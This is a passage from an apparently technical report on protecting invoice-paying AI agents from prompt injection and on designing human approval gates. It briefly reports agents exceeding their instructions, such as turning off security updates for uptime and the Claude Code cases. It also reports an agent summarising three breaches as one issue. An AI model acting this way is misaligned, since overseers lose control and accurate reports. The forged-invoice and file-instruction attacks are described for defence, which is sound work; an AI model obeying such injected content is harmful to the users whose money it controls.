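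The rule is meant to stop a successful prompt injection from completing the most damaging kind of attack. For example, an agent that reads a malicious email but can't send anything can't forward the inbox to a stranger. This assumes that the designer has classified every input and tool correctly, and that nothing harmful passes from one session to the next. If a session that reads untrusted email leaves a free-text summary for a session that can make payments, the summary can carry injected instructions with it.

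Under the rule, an agent can't process an invoice from email to payment without supervision. But Meta accepts "another reliable means of validation" in place of a person, and the checks on payments up to $2,000 could reasonably count, because they compare the invoice with records the agent can't edit. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that people may confirm a warning without thinking. The rule is useful to consider early in a design, but it is too coarse to be the only control.

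### The 2025 design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, offer more detailed designs. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility:

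| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still affect | Work it prevents or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action runs, if the attacker writes the request | Any task in which the model must read a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | The values in those calls | Choosing new steps because of what it reads |
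| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer for that document | Tasks that don't divide by document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans while a quarantined one reads | The values the quarantined model returns | Planning that depends on the content |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | The values the program handles | Steps the program didn't anticipate |
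| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the removal | Replies that need the original wording |

In one of the paper's examples, an agent collects this month's invoices and emails them to an accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. Instructions in a malicious file can cause that file to be included, but they can't make the agent send other files elsewhere.

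The guarantees depend on the software enforcing the restrictions and, for most of the patterns, on the user's request being honest. Plan-then-execute would be a poor choice on its own for Maria's agent because the steps for a forged invoice are the same as for a genuine one, and the attacker needs to change only the account number. The company also has to control the values in the plan, and CaMeL adds that control.

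### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines code-then-execute with information-flow control. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, and a quarantined model extracts values from emails and documents. An interpreter runs the program, tracks each value's source and permitted readers, and checks them against a policy before every tool call.

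In CaMeL, untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new tool call. CaMeL's policies also stop untrusted values from reaching sensitive calls. These protections depend on the user's request being trustworthy, the labels and policies being correct, and the interpreter having no faults. CaMeL is unsuitable for open-ended work in which the agent must read something before it can decide what kind of action to take.

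Three groups ran CaMeL on AgentDojo in 2026:

| Test | Model | CaMeL's policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, 16 banking tasks | GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Same | GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Same | MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| Same | MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all 97 tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 50.5% | Not tested |
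| Hu and colleagues, all 97 tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default settings | 30.9% | 0.0% |

Garby and colleagues ran each task three times and counted attacks only in runs that finished. The last row comes from *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), in which CaMeL had three attempts at each plan instead of the usual ten. *Twin Agent* gives the original paper's figure as about 35%. Without any defence, the same model completed 61.9% of tasks, and 41.5% of attacks succeeded.

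The security results are strong, but turning the policies on cut completion of the banking tasks by nearly half. Several of those tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which is close to an invoice agent's daily work. The drop would probably be smaller for Maria's company, which sends such payments for review instead of refusing them.

The policies matter because separating the two models did not stop every attack. With the policies off, CaMeL twice let an attack through on a task that asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The model had written a program that could carry out any instruction it found in the file, so the file's contents could determine what the agent did.

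CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without its data policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial tasks. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding the team's separate channels reduced completion for those two models by less than one further point.

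### Newer designs and the case they leave open

Several 2026 designs try to recover the lost usefulness. In Twin Agent, the reader sends the acting agent free-text hints of up to 100 or 200 characters, and a detector screens them. Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks on AgentDojo, and 0.1% of attacks succeeded. On software repair tasks, Hu and colleagues also tested a stronger attack designed with knowledge of the defence, and 4.7% of attempts succeeded. The design relies on short injections being hard to write, which may not remain true, so typed messages are safer for payments.

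*Trident* sets a cumulative limit on how much hidden data may influence the planner over a whole task, and refuses any step that would exceed it. This addresses a weakness of typed messages, since many small answers can together carry more information than any one of them.

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent with labels that are always on and an interpreter whose security properties they proved by computer. Its planner may endorse specific uses of untrusted data, but only before it has seen any. Randori completed 65–75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

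Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a document and follow its payment instructions. The attacker had replaced the document. Randori blocked the attack when it ran without endorsement, but it also completed fewer tasks. An attack of the same kind succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's developers considered it outside the problem they were solving.

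The $7,400 invoice closely resembles this case. Labels show that the new account number came from an email, and separated agents prevent the email from changing anything else. Neither control shows whether the supplier really changed banks, because a genuine notice and a forged one arrive in the same way, so Maria still has to phone the supplier.

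## Choosing which actions a person must approve

A person should approve a new bank account on an emailed invoice, because only a person can find out whether it is genuine. For most of the agent's other actions, it is harder to decide whether approval is needed. AWS warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending them all to a reviewer produces "rubber-stamp approvals", but without any review, nobody can stop an action that the rules wrongly allow.

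### Five criteria for an approval gate

Severity and reversibility usually matter most. A wrong entry in the company's own books does little harm and a clerk can correct it, while money sent to a criminal may be unrecoverable within minutes. IMDA adds that an action is hard to reverse if it creates further obligations, as a contract or a sale does.

Legal effect should be considered separately from cost, because an action that involves little money can still bind the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. The paper cites Moffatt v Air Canada, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If the invoice agent answers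 a supplier's email and accepts a $50 late-payment charge, the company may have to pay it, so a person should approve the reply.

Novelty matters because an agent's record on ordinary invoices is poor evidence of how it will handle an unusual one. Guidance differs on actions that nobody foresaw. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) refers every action that no rule forbids or permits to a person, while IMDA recommends refusing any action that no approval policy covers. Asking a person suits a coding assistant, whose user sees new commands all day. Refusal is better for payments, where new kinds of request are rare and the company can take a day to write a rule for one.

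The last criterion is whether anyone has the time, information and expertise to review the action properly. IMDA gives the example of people who use agents to write software but lack the engineering knowledge to judge the code. If an action could do serious harm and nobody can judge it, an approval gate won't help, and the company should not let the agent take that action.

### Why the agent shouldn't set the criteria

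The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an agent's designers or operators, and never the agent itself, decide when it needs approval. Agents sometimes reach a goal in a way nobody wanted. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to clear as many invoices as possible might similarly classify a doubtful payment as routine.

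Prompt injection is another reason to classify actions by fixed rules, since an email that misleads the model about a bank account can also mislead it about the risk. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to make the final classification, rather than a language model that has read the same untrusted content.

The model's assessment can still be an extra input. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Framework supports escalation when an agent's confidence falls below a threshold. That would help with a badly scanned invoice, but not with a forged one that the model accepts with high confidence. The agent should be able to add a review but never remove one. IMDA suggests letting users set their own approval limits, and these should likewise only add reviews. Maria could ask to see every payment above $1,000, but she shouldn't be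 able to raise the $2,000 limit to $5,000.

### Three tiers at Dayos

IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, applied criteria like these to its own IT support. Dayos scored every type of ticket on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
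|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution, adjust it until the user confirms, and carry it out without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
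| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

A reviewer also audits a sample of tier 1 tickets every two weeks. Dayos says the agent replaced its previous ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences. IMDA's case study shows how to sort actions, but readers can't judge how well the sorting works because it gives no error rates.

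The lowest tier also looks less safe than its label suggests. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an administrator can reverse the reset but not the theft of whatever the impostor reads before the next audit. Asking the user to confirm doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the one confirming. A company copying this scheme should check whether it can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

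AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* includes a "notify" tier, in which the agent acts and tells an operator. Notification is useful only if the operator can step in before the harm is done. An operator can usually correct a wrong calendar entry in time, but probably can't stop an instant bank transfer.

### When a review is worth its cost

Tiers still leave the question of where to set a limit such as $2,000. A simple rule is that review pays when:

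error probability × loss × reviewer's chance of catching the error > cost of review

Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, and a review costs $4 of a clerk's time. These figures are only illustrative. For two payments, the expected saving is:

- $7,400 payment: 0.005 × $7,400 × 0.60 = $22.20, so the review is worth $4.
- $300 payment: 0.005 × $300 × 0.60 = $0.90, so it isn't.

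The break-even point is $4 ÷ (0.005 × 0.60), or about $1,333. The company's $2,000 limit would equal the break-even point if the agent got one payment in 300 wrong.

Under the same rule, a changed bank account needs review at any ordinary payment amount. If 5% of invoices with new account details were fraudulent, reviewing a $300 payment would save an average of $9.

This result is more permissive than some of the guidance. AWS's baseline requires stricter approval for all financial transactions, and IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a checkpoint. Both are sensible starting points for a company that doesn't yet know its agent's error rate. Once the company has a record of small payments to known accounts, reviewing every such payment probably costs more than it saves.

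The calculation assumes that the company loses the whole payment, but an honest supplier will usually return a duplicate. The cost of review should include delays and valid payments that reviewers reject. The 60% will fall if reviewers see so many requests that they stop reading them. A company can estimate the error rate by auditing a random sample of payments that nobody reviewed.

Blycha and colleagues note that negligence law similarly weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. They argue that a responsible director therefore couldn't deploy an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it.

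### Rare and very large losses

The cost rule works badly for rare disasters because nobody knows their probability. Suppose an agent could send a single payment of $2 million, and the company has seen 10,000 payments without an error of that kind. That record is compatible with an error rate of one in ten million, which would make a review worth $0.12, and with a rate of about three in 10,000, which would make it worth $360. The rule can therefore justify either requiring a review or skipping it.

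Averages are also the wrong measure when one loss could close the company. A business that makes thousands of small payments can absorb an occasional bad one and still come out ahead, but not if a single loss leaves it unable to pay its staff. Human approval wouldn't remove that risk, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would still miss the rest.

Actions that could cause losses of this size need a fixed rule that applies whatever the estimated probability of the loss. The company can deny the agent the action, as it does with payments above $10,000, or require two people to approve it. Some actions that involve no payment also need a fixed rule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to hold every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, because the deletion could hide many other actions.

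### The life of an approval request

When the policy check returns "review", the system creates an approval request, which can pass through these states:

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent submits the payment, and the policy check sends it for review |
| Saved | The system stores the exact payment, the facts behind it and the policy version |
| Shown | An authorised reviewer opens the request |
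| Approved | The reviewer permits this payment once |
| Edited | The reviewer changes something, which closes the request and creates a new proposal |
| Rejected | The payment can't run, and the agent can't submit it again under another number |
| Expired | Nobody decided in time, or the payment didn't run while the approval was valid |
| Executed | The system repeats its checks, uses up the approval and sends the payment |

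AWS recommends saving the full context before notifying the reviewer. Otherwise, a crash could leave the reviewer with a message about a payment whose details have been lost. The reviewer uses a separate approval application, which holds the credential for resuming the workflow, so the agent can't approve its own request.

An edited payment has to go through every check again, because a reviewer who changes $7,400 to $74,000 by mistake has created a payment that the policy would refuse. Somebody else should approve the edited payment, because the reviewer helped create it.

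The request needs two time limits. The first is for the reviewer's decision and might run until the end of the next working day. If the reviewer hasn't decided by then, AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or blocking the action. A missing response must never count as approval. The second limit is for the time between approval and payment, and can be a few minutes. The agent must also stop safely after a rejection or an expiry.

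An approval should cover exact values. If the system records only that someone approved "the Northgate invoice", a faulty or deceived agent could change the account afterwards. To prevent this, the system can calculate a hash of the payment's details at approval and check that it still matches before sending the money. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any detail does. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) adds that the screen and the later check must use the same content, so that the reviewer can't approve one thing while the system checks another.

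The system also has to repeat its other checks before it pays, in case the company has blocklisted the supplier since the approval, as in an example from Zhang and colleagues. Their system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the task, gives it an expiry time and allows it to be used only once. It marks the approval as used just before acting, so a crash can't make it available again.

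*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an approval, which records a decision, from an allowance, which is current permission to act. In its example, an AI agent that handles insurance claims may approve those below $5,000, and it approves one for $4,800. Before payment, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval stays in the record, but the change cancels the allowance, and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. Changing the estimate back to $4,800 wouldn't restore the allowance.

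Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 cases they had scripted themselves. In 15 of them, a later change invalidated an approval. Their system held 14 of the affected actions and compensated for the other, which had properly started before the facts changed. The comparison system missed all 15, but they had deliberately built it without a second check. They acknowledge that an ordinary policy check just before execution could catch many of the same changes.

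The replay is more informative about the extra review work. The share of proposed actions sent to a person rose from 11.6% to 32.6%. Part of that increase depends on which changes cancel an allowance. Five cases full of unrelated events produced 74 repeat checks when the system treated every change to a case as relevant, and none when it tracked only the facts behind each decision. For an invoice, those facts include the amount, the supplier's account and status, the unpaid part of the order and the reviewer's authority. If the company leaves one of these facts off the list, an approval can remain in force after that fact changes.

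### Who should approve the new bank account

The company's rules so far let Maria approve the $7,400 payment to the new account. This is a weakness because the agent acts for her, so she would be both starting and approving the payment. Separation of duties, the rule that no single person or program may do both for a sensitive action, is meant to prevent this.

The company can accept Maria's approval for a payment to the account on file if another department placed the order and someone else entered the bank details. A payment to a new account lacks that protection, because a dishonest clerk could email the company an invoice that names her own account, let the agent propose the payment and then approve it. An honest clerk might also approve a fraudulent payment if she has exchanged friendly emails with the fraudster for a week and already believes the story.

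The request should therefore go to Helen, another clerk who may approve payments up to $10,000. (Daniel can't approve it because his limit is $1,000.) Helen might see this:

```text
PAYMENT REQUEST 2207                 Decide by 5 p.m. tomorrow

Pay       $7,400.00 to Northgate Supplies
For       Invoice 8841, order 48213 ($7,400.00 unpaid)
Started   By invoice-agent, acting for Maria

WARNING: NEW BANK ACCOUNT
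On file   Ends 4417. 38 payments since March 2021
Invoice   Ends 9052. Never used
Source    Emailed invoice, sender not verified

Phone the supplier on the number on file: 555-0142
Do not use a number from the invoice or email.

Who confirmed the new account, and when? ______________

[ Reject ]   [ Edit ]   [ Approve this payment once ]
```

Helen makes the phone call herself, because a note that Maria has already phoned is only as reliable as Maria. The written answer follows IMDA's suggestion that reviewers justify their decisions on high-risk actions.

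Ordinary code fills in every line of the reviewer's main screen from the company's records and the saved payment. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning too, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. The reasoning could also repeat a forger's persuasive story, so it is better to put it behind a link than to show it there.

Summaries can also hide the facts that matter. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, an insurance agent finds three breaches of the underwriting guidelines, reduces them to "one material issue" and recommends going ahead. A junior underwriter approves on the strength of the summary, without having the authority to do so. Helen's screen would prevent both problems if it showed each warning separately and the system checked her authority:

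```text
REFUSE an approval if the reviewer
  - is the person the agent is acting for
  - changed the supplier's record or edited this payment
  - may not approve this amount
```

A second agent is a poor substitute for Helen, because two agents that read the same forged invoice may make the same mistake, and neither can be held accountable for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but they add a person when the stakes are high.

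Helen's approval shouldn't change the account on file. Changing the account is a separate, more dangerous action, because later payments of up to $2,000 would then go to the new account without review.

### Approvals that last for a session

Some work involves so many small steps that approving each one is impractical. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use, varies how long an approval lasts. As IMDA describes it, the agent may read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or for that command.

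A session limit stops permission given yesterday from applying to a different task today. Oddly, the longer-lasting permission covers shell commands, which can do more damage than most edits. Tencent's CodeBuddy partly compensates by monitoring commands and prompting for approval again when one looks suspicious. For example, if an engineer has permanently allowed a command that downloads documentation, CodeBuddy can prompt again when a similar command also writes an unexpected file.

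CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, before running a long database command, it tells the engineer that it will create a compressed backup, where it will save the file, and that the original database won't change. This explanation is much easier to judge than the command, but it leaves out the fact that the backup is another copy of any sensitive data. A reviewer who reads only the explanation depends on it being complete. The important details of a payment fit on one screen, so the system should show the values themselves.

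AWS accepts lasting approvals for routine operations but wants each one limited to a specific command, form of input or resource. Someone must be able to audit and revoke it, and riskier actions should need regular reconfirmation or not qualify for lasting approval. AWS advises against approving all future actions of one type, as "always allow payments" would.

### Single actions, plans and standing mandates

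A person can also give approval before the details of an action exist:

| What the person approves | When | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | Just before it runs | A payment to a new account | Frequent requests tire the reviewer |
| A plan | Before the work starts | A batch of related steps | Some values aren't known yet |
| A standing mandate | Days or weeks ahead | Routine payments on fixed terms | It allows anything its terms fail to exclude |

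Approval of single actions is the most common choice in the 15 systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Approval of plans is useful when the reviewer can improve them. Maria might see that the agent's plan is to pay eleven invoices and query three, and move one from the payment list to the query list before the agent starts. IMDA suggests that editing a plan can be more productive than accepting or rejecting it.

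A person approving an agent's plan can't tell from the plan whether an invoice is forged. Their approval should therefore cover only which steps the agent takes, and each payment should still go through the policy check. If the agent changes the plan, a person should approve the new one.

A standing mandate sets the terms within which an agent may later act unsupervised. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents to set these terms for purchases. Under its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate authorises the agent to buy particular goods, and a Payment Mandate authorises it to pay for them.

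If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign "closed" mandates for it. The merchant has already signed the contents of the checkout, and each mandate includes a hash of that signed checkout. If anyone changes the price or the goods, the hash no longer matches.

If the user won't be present, they sign "open" mandates that contain constraints and name the agent's public key. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol AP2* gives the example of buying a new model of trainers from a named shop for less than €250 when they go on sale next Tuesday. The agent later signs closed mandates for the purchase. The merchant and the payment companies check the agent's signature and compare the purchase with each constraint that applies.

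AP2 has several good safeguards. Neither the screen on which the user signs nor the checks may rely on a language model. Open mandates should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, so that it doesn't buy the trainers twice. But this rule depends on the shopping agent obeying it, and the specification describes that agent as a potential attacker. The merchant or payment company should therefore also keep a record of the mandates it has accepted.

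A signature proves only that the user agreed to the terms, which may be flawed. If the user forgets to specify a shoe size, the agent can buy the wrong size and still satisfy every constraint.

Maria's company can't use AP2 directly for an emailed invoice, because the supplier hasn't signed a checkout. The head of accounts payable can still sign a weekly mandate modelled on Terminal 3's payroll credential. It should list the open orders, a maximum total and the bank account on file for each supplier. The $7,400 payment would fall outside the mandate because the new account isn't on the list, and the request would go to Helen.

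## How well reviewers catch mistakes

Sending the $7,400 payment to Helen for approval helps only if she notices what is wrong with it. Her screen shows the new account and an instruction to phone the supplier, but on a busy afternoon she may approve the payment without calling.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, knew about this problem long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Alert fatigue occurs when people stop reading warnings because most turn out to be harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same effect in people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests. It also warns of anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

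Reviewers who only supervise can also lose the skills they need to catch mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in the 1980s that automating routine work leaves people to deal with the failures while taking away their practice. A clerk who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for a year will find it harder to spot a bad match.

Expertise may only partly protect reviewers from relying too much on automation. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more encouraging about experts. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four used experts doing realistic work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Helen knows the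 suppliers and answers for her decisions, so she may do better than those online workers.

### Four experiments with AI agents

Four experiments published in 2026 measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked people who knew Python to check an agent's code. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had technology workers judge answers from a web-browsing agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. In the largest experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the test replaced one permission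 request with a clearly dangerous command.

| Experiment | People | Mistakes to catch | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Defects in code that passed the tests provided | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Wrong answers to research questions | 26 of 48 (54%) |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | Actions beyond the assigned task | 142 of 238 (60%) |
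| Anthropic | 1,053 | One dangerous command each | 143 of 1,053 (14%) |

The four tasks differ too much to give one general rate, but people missed a large share of the mistakes in each. They also rarely realised they had missed something. When Dissanayake's participants missed a defect and rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared an ordinary record of an agent's steps with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each version. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary record. The new interface may have reassured them by showing green ticks beside requirements that the agent had assessed as met, even when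 that assessment was wrong. With only 12 participants, the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

Yan's 60% depends on what counts as a mistake. Of 34 people, 30 allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Many probably thought the call was helpful. Excluding it raises the share of actions blocked to 68%. But about a third of the group also let the agent read private messages or buy a $25 lounge pass, and those actions are harder to defend.

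### What users of a coding agent approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that, in ordinary use, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or they may have more reasons to change a plan than to refuse a command.

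People approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience with an agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This works for code that they can inspect and restore, but noticing a mistaken bank transfer after it has gone out doesn't reverse it.

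Many users also switch off permission requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions. The company's alternative, auto mode, sends risky-looking actions to a classifier, which allows or blocks them. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people.

Its performance varies with the test:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
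|---|---|
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude Code exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The last figure comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which attributes many of the misses to file edits that never reached the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In accounts payable, the equivalent mistake would be treating "pay Northgate" as permission to use Northgate's new account.

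Anthropic also reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The company sells the product it tested, and its paid testers weren't protecting their own work. The comparison is still good evidence that routine human approval of commands is weak, but it does little to show that the classifier could replace a careful reviewer. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

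### Why finance and HR may be different

A developer answers permission requests in the middle of other work, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Helen reviews payments as part of her job, has the old account number to compare with the new one, and can phone someone who knows the answer. These are reasons to expect her to catch more than 14%.

On the other hand, code often fails visibly when it is wrong. Dissanayake's participants readily found faults that made a test fail, but a payment to the wrong account looks like a correct one until the real supplier complains. Version control, which stores earlier copies of code, also makes many coding mistakes easier to undo than a mistaken payment.

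Hiring mistakes are even harder to catch because reviewers may never learn that a candidate they rejected would have done well. IMDA's case study of X0PA, a recruitment software company, describes agents that score how well candidates match a job, while people decide whom to shortlist and hire. IMDA reports that X0PA trains users to recognise cases the agents misjudge, such as unusual career paths, but gives no figures for how often they do. A recruiter who sees the score first may also anchor on it. The company could test this by having recruiters assess some candidates before they see the scores.

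### A thousand requests a day

Suppose a larger company's agents send 1,000 requests a day to people who spend 40 seconds on each. The reviews take about 11 hours a day, so the company needs at least two full-time reviewers. If five of the requests are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of them, two still pass. If they catch only 14%, the rate in Anthropic's test, about four pass.

Sending reviewers fewer requests gives them more time for each. If better rules cut the number to 100, the same 11 hours would allow almost seven minutes per request, enough for a phone call. But if those 100 include only four of the five mistakes, the fifth goes through without review, and the company does better only if its reviewers catch more than three of the four, or over 75%.

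Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 actions by coding agents. In one version, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. In that version, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 64%. This result depends on the assumed fatigue and doesn't show how quickly real people tire. Anthropic's test gives the assumption some support, because people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

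Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of requests is not enough. A second group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the actions beyond the task. Participants had set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of those actions when asked. The session lasted only minutes, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference. Reviewers also need to know clearly what the task permits.

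Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. A company can limit how many requests each reviewer receives in an hour and hold the rest. Payments over the limit must wait for review rather than go through automatically.

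### Measuring the quality of review

IMDA recommends tracking the override rate (the share of actions that reviewers reject or change) and reviewers' response times. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and very short response times may mean that they aren't reading. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

Neither measure shows whether the decisions are right. If five of 1,000 requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects those five, an override rate of 0.5%. A reviewer who rejects five good requests and approves all the bad ones has the same rate. An excellent reviewer will also reject fewer requests as the agent improves.

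Response time is more informative but still ambiguous. Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But Helen may have a request open for ten minutes because she is on the phone to the supplier or at lunch. It is better to compare her time with her own usual time on similar requests than with a fast colleague's. A sudden fall in her response time is a reason to check her decisions.

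#### Seeded test cases

A company can directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by sending them requests it knows are wrong. For example, it could send Helen an invented invoice with a changed account and record whether she approves it. The payment system must recognise the test invoice and block payment. Anthropic's experiment had a similar safeguard, since it changed only the text that testers saw and no approval could run the dangerous command.

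A company needs many tests to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 120 caught out of 200, the range narrows to about 53–67%. A small company should therefore combine results across reviewers and months. The planted mistakes must also resemble real ones, because obvious mistakes would inflate everyone's catch rate.

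Feedback from such tests may improve review. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and detection of hidden defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the rise. The benefit of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that occasional tests throughout the year would work better than one training day.

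#### Sampling and rotation

Seeded cases test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to invent. To find other kinds, a second person should recheck a random sample of completed actions, including ones the agent took without review. This person shouldn't see the first reviewer's decision, because it could influence their own.

Sampling finds rare mistakes slowly. If two wrong payments get through among roughly 1,000 each day, a daily sample of 100 will include a wrong one about every five days. The company can find mistakes sooner by sampling more heavily from new suppliers and large amounts, but it also needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

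Rotation means moving people to other work before their attention drops, and changing who reviews which suppliers. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test makes shorter review periods sensible, although the test didn't measure whether a break or a fresh reviewer restores the higher rate. A company could find out by comparing reviewers' results on seeded cases early and late in each shift. Rotation also makes it harder for a dishonest clerk to choose who approves a payment.

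### Agents as reviewers

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend multi-agent approval for moderate-stakes actions. One advantage is that an agent doesn't get tired after 50 requests. The benefit of using several agents depends on whether they make different mistakes.

Suppose each reviewing agent misses 20% of bad payments, and any one of them can stop a payment. If their mistakes are independent, two agents both miss 20% × 20% = 4%. Now suppose that half of each agent's misses are forgeries good enough to fool every agent. These make up 10% of bad payments, and adding reviewers doesn't help with them:

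| Number of agents | Missed if mistakes are independent | Missed if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

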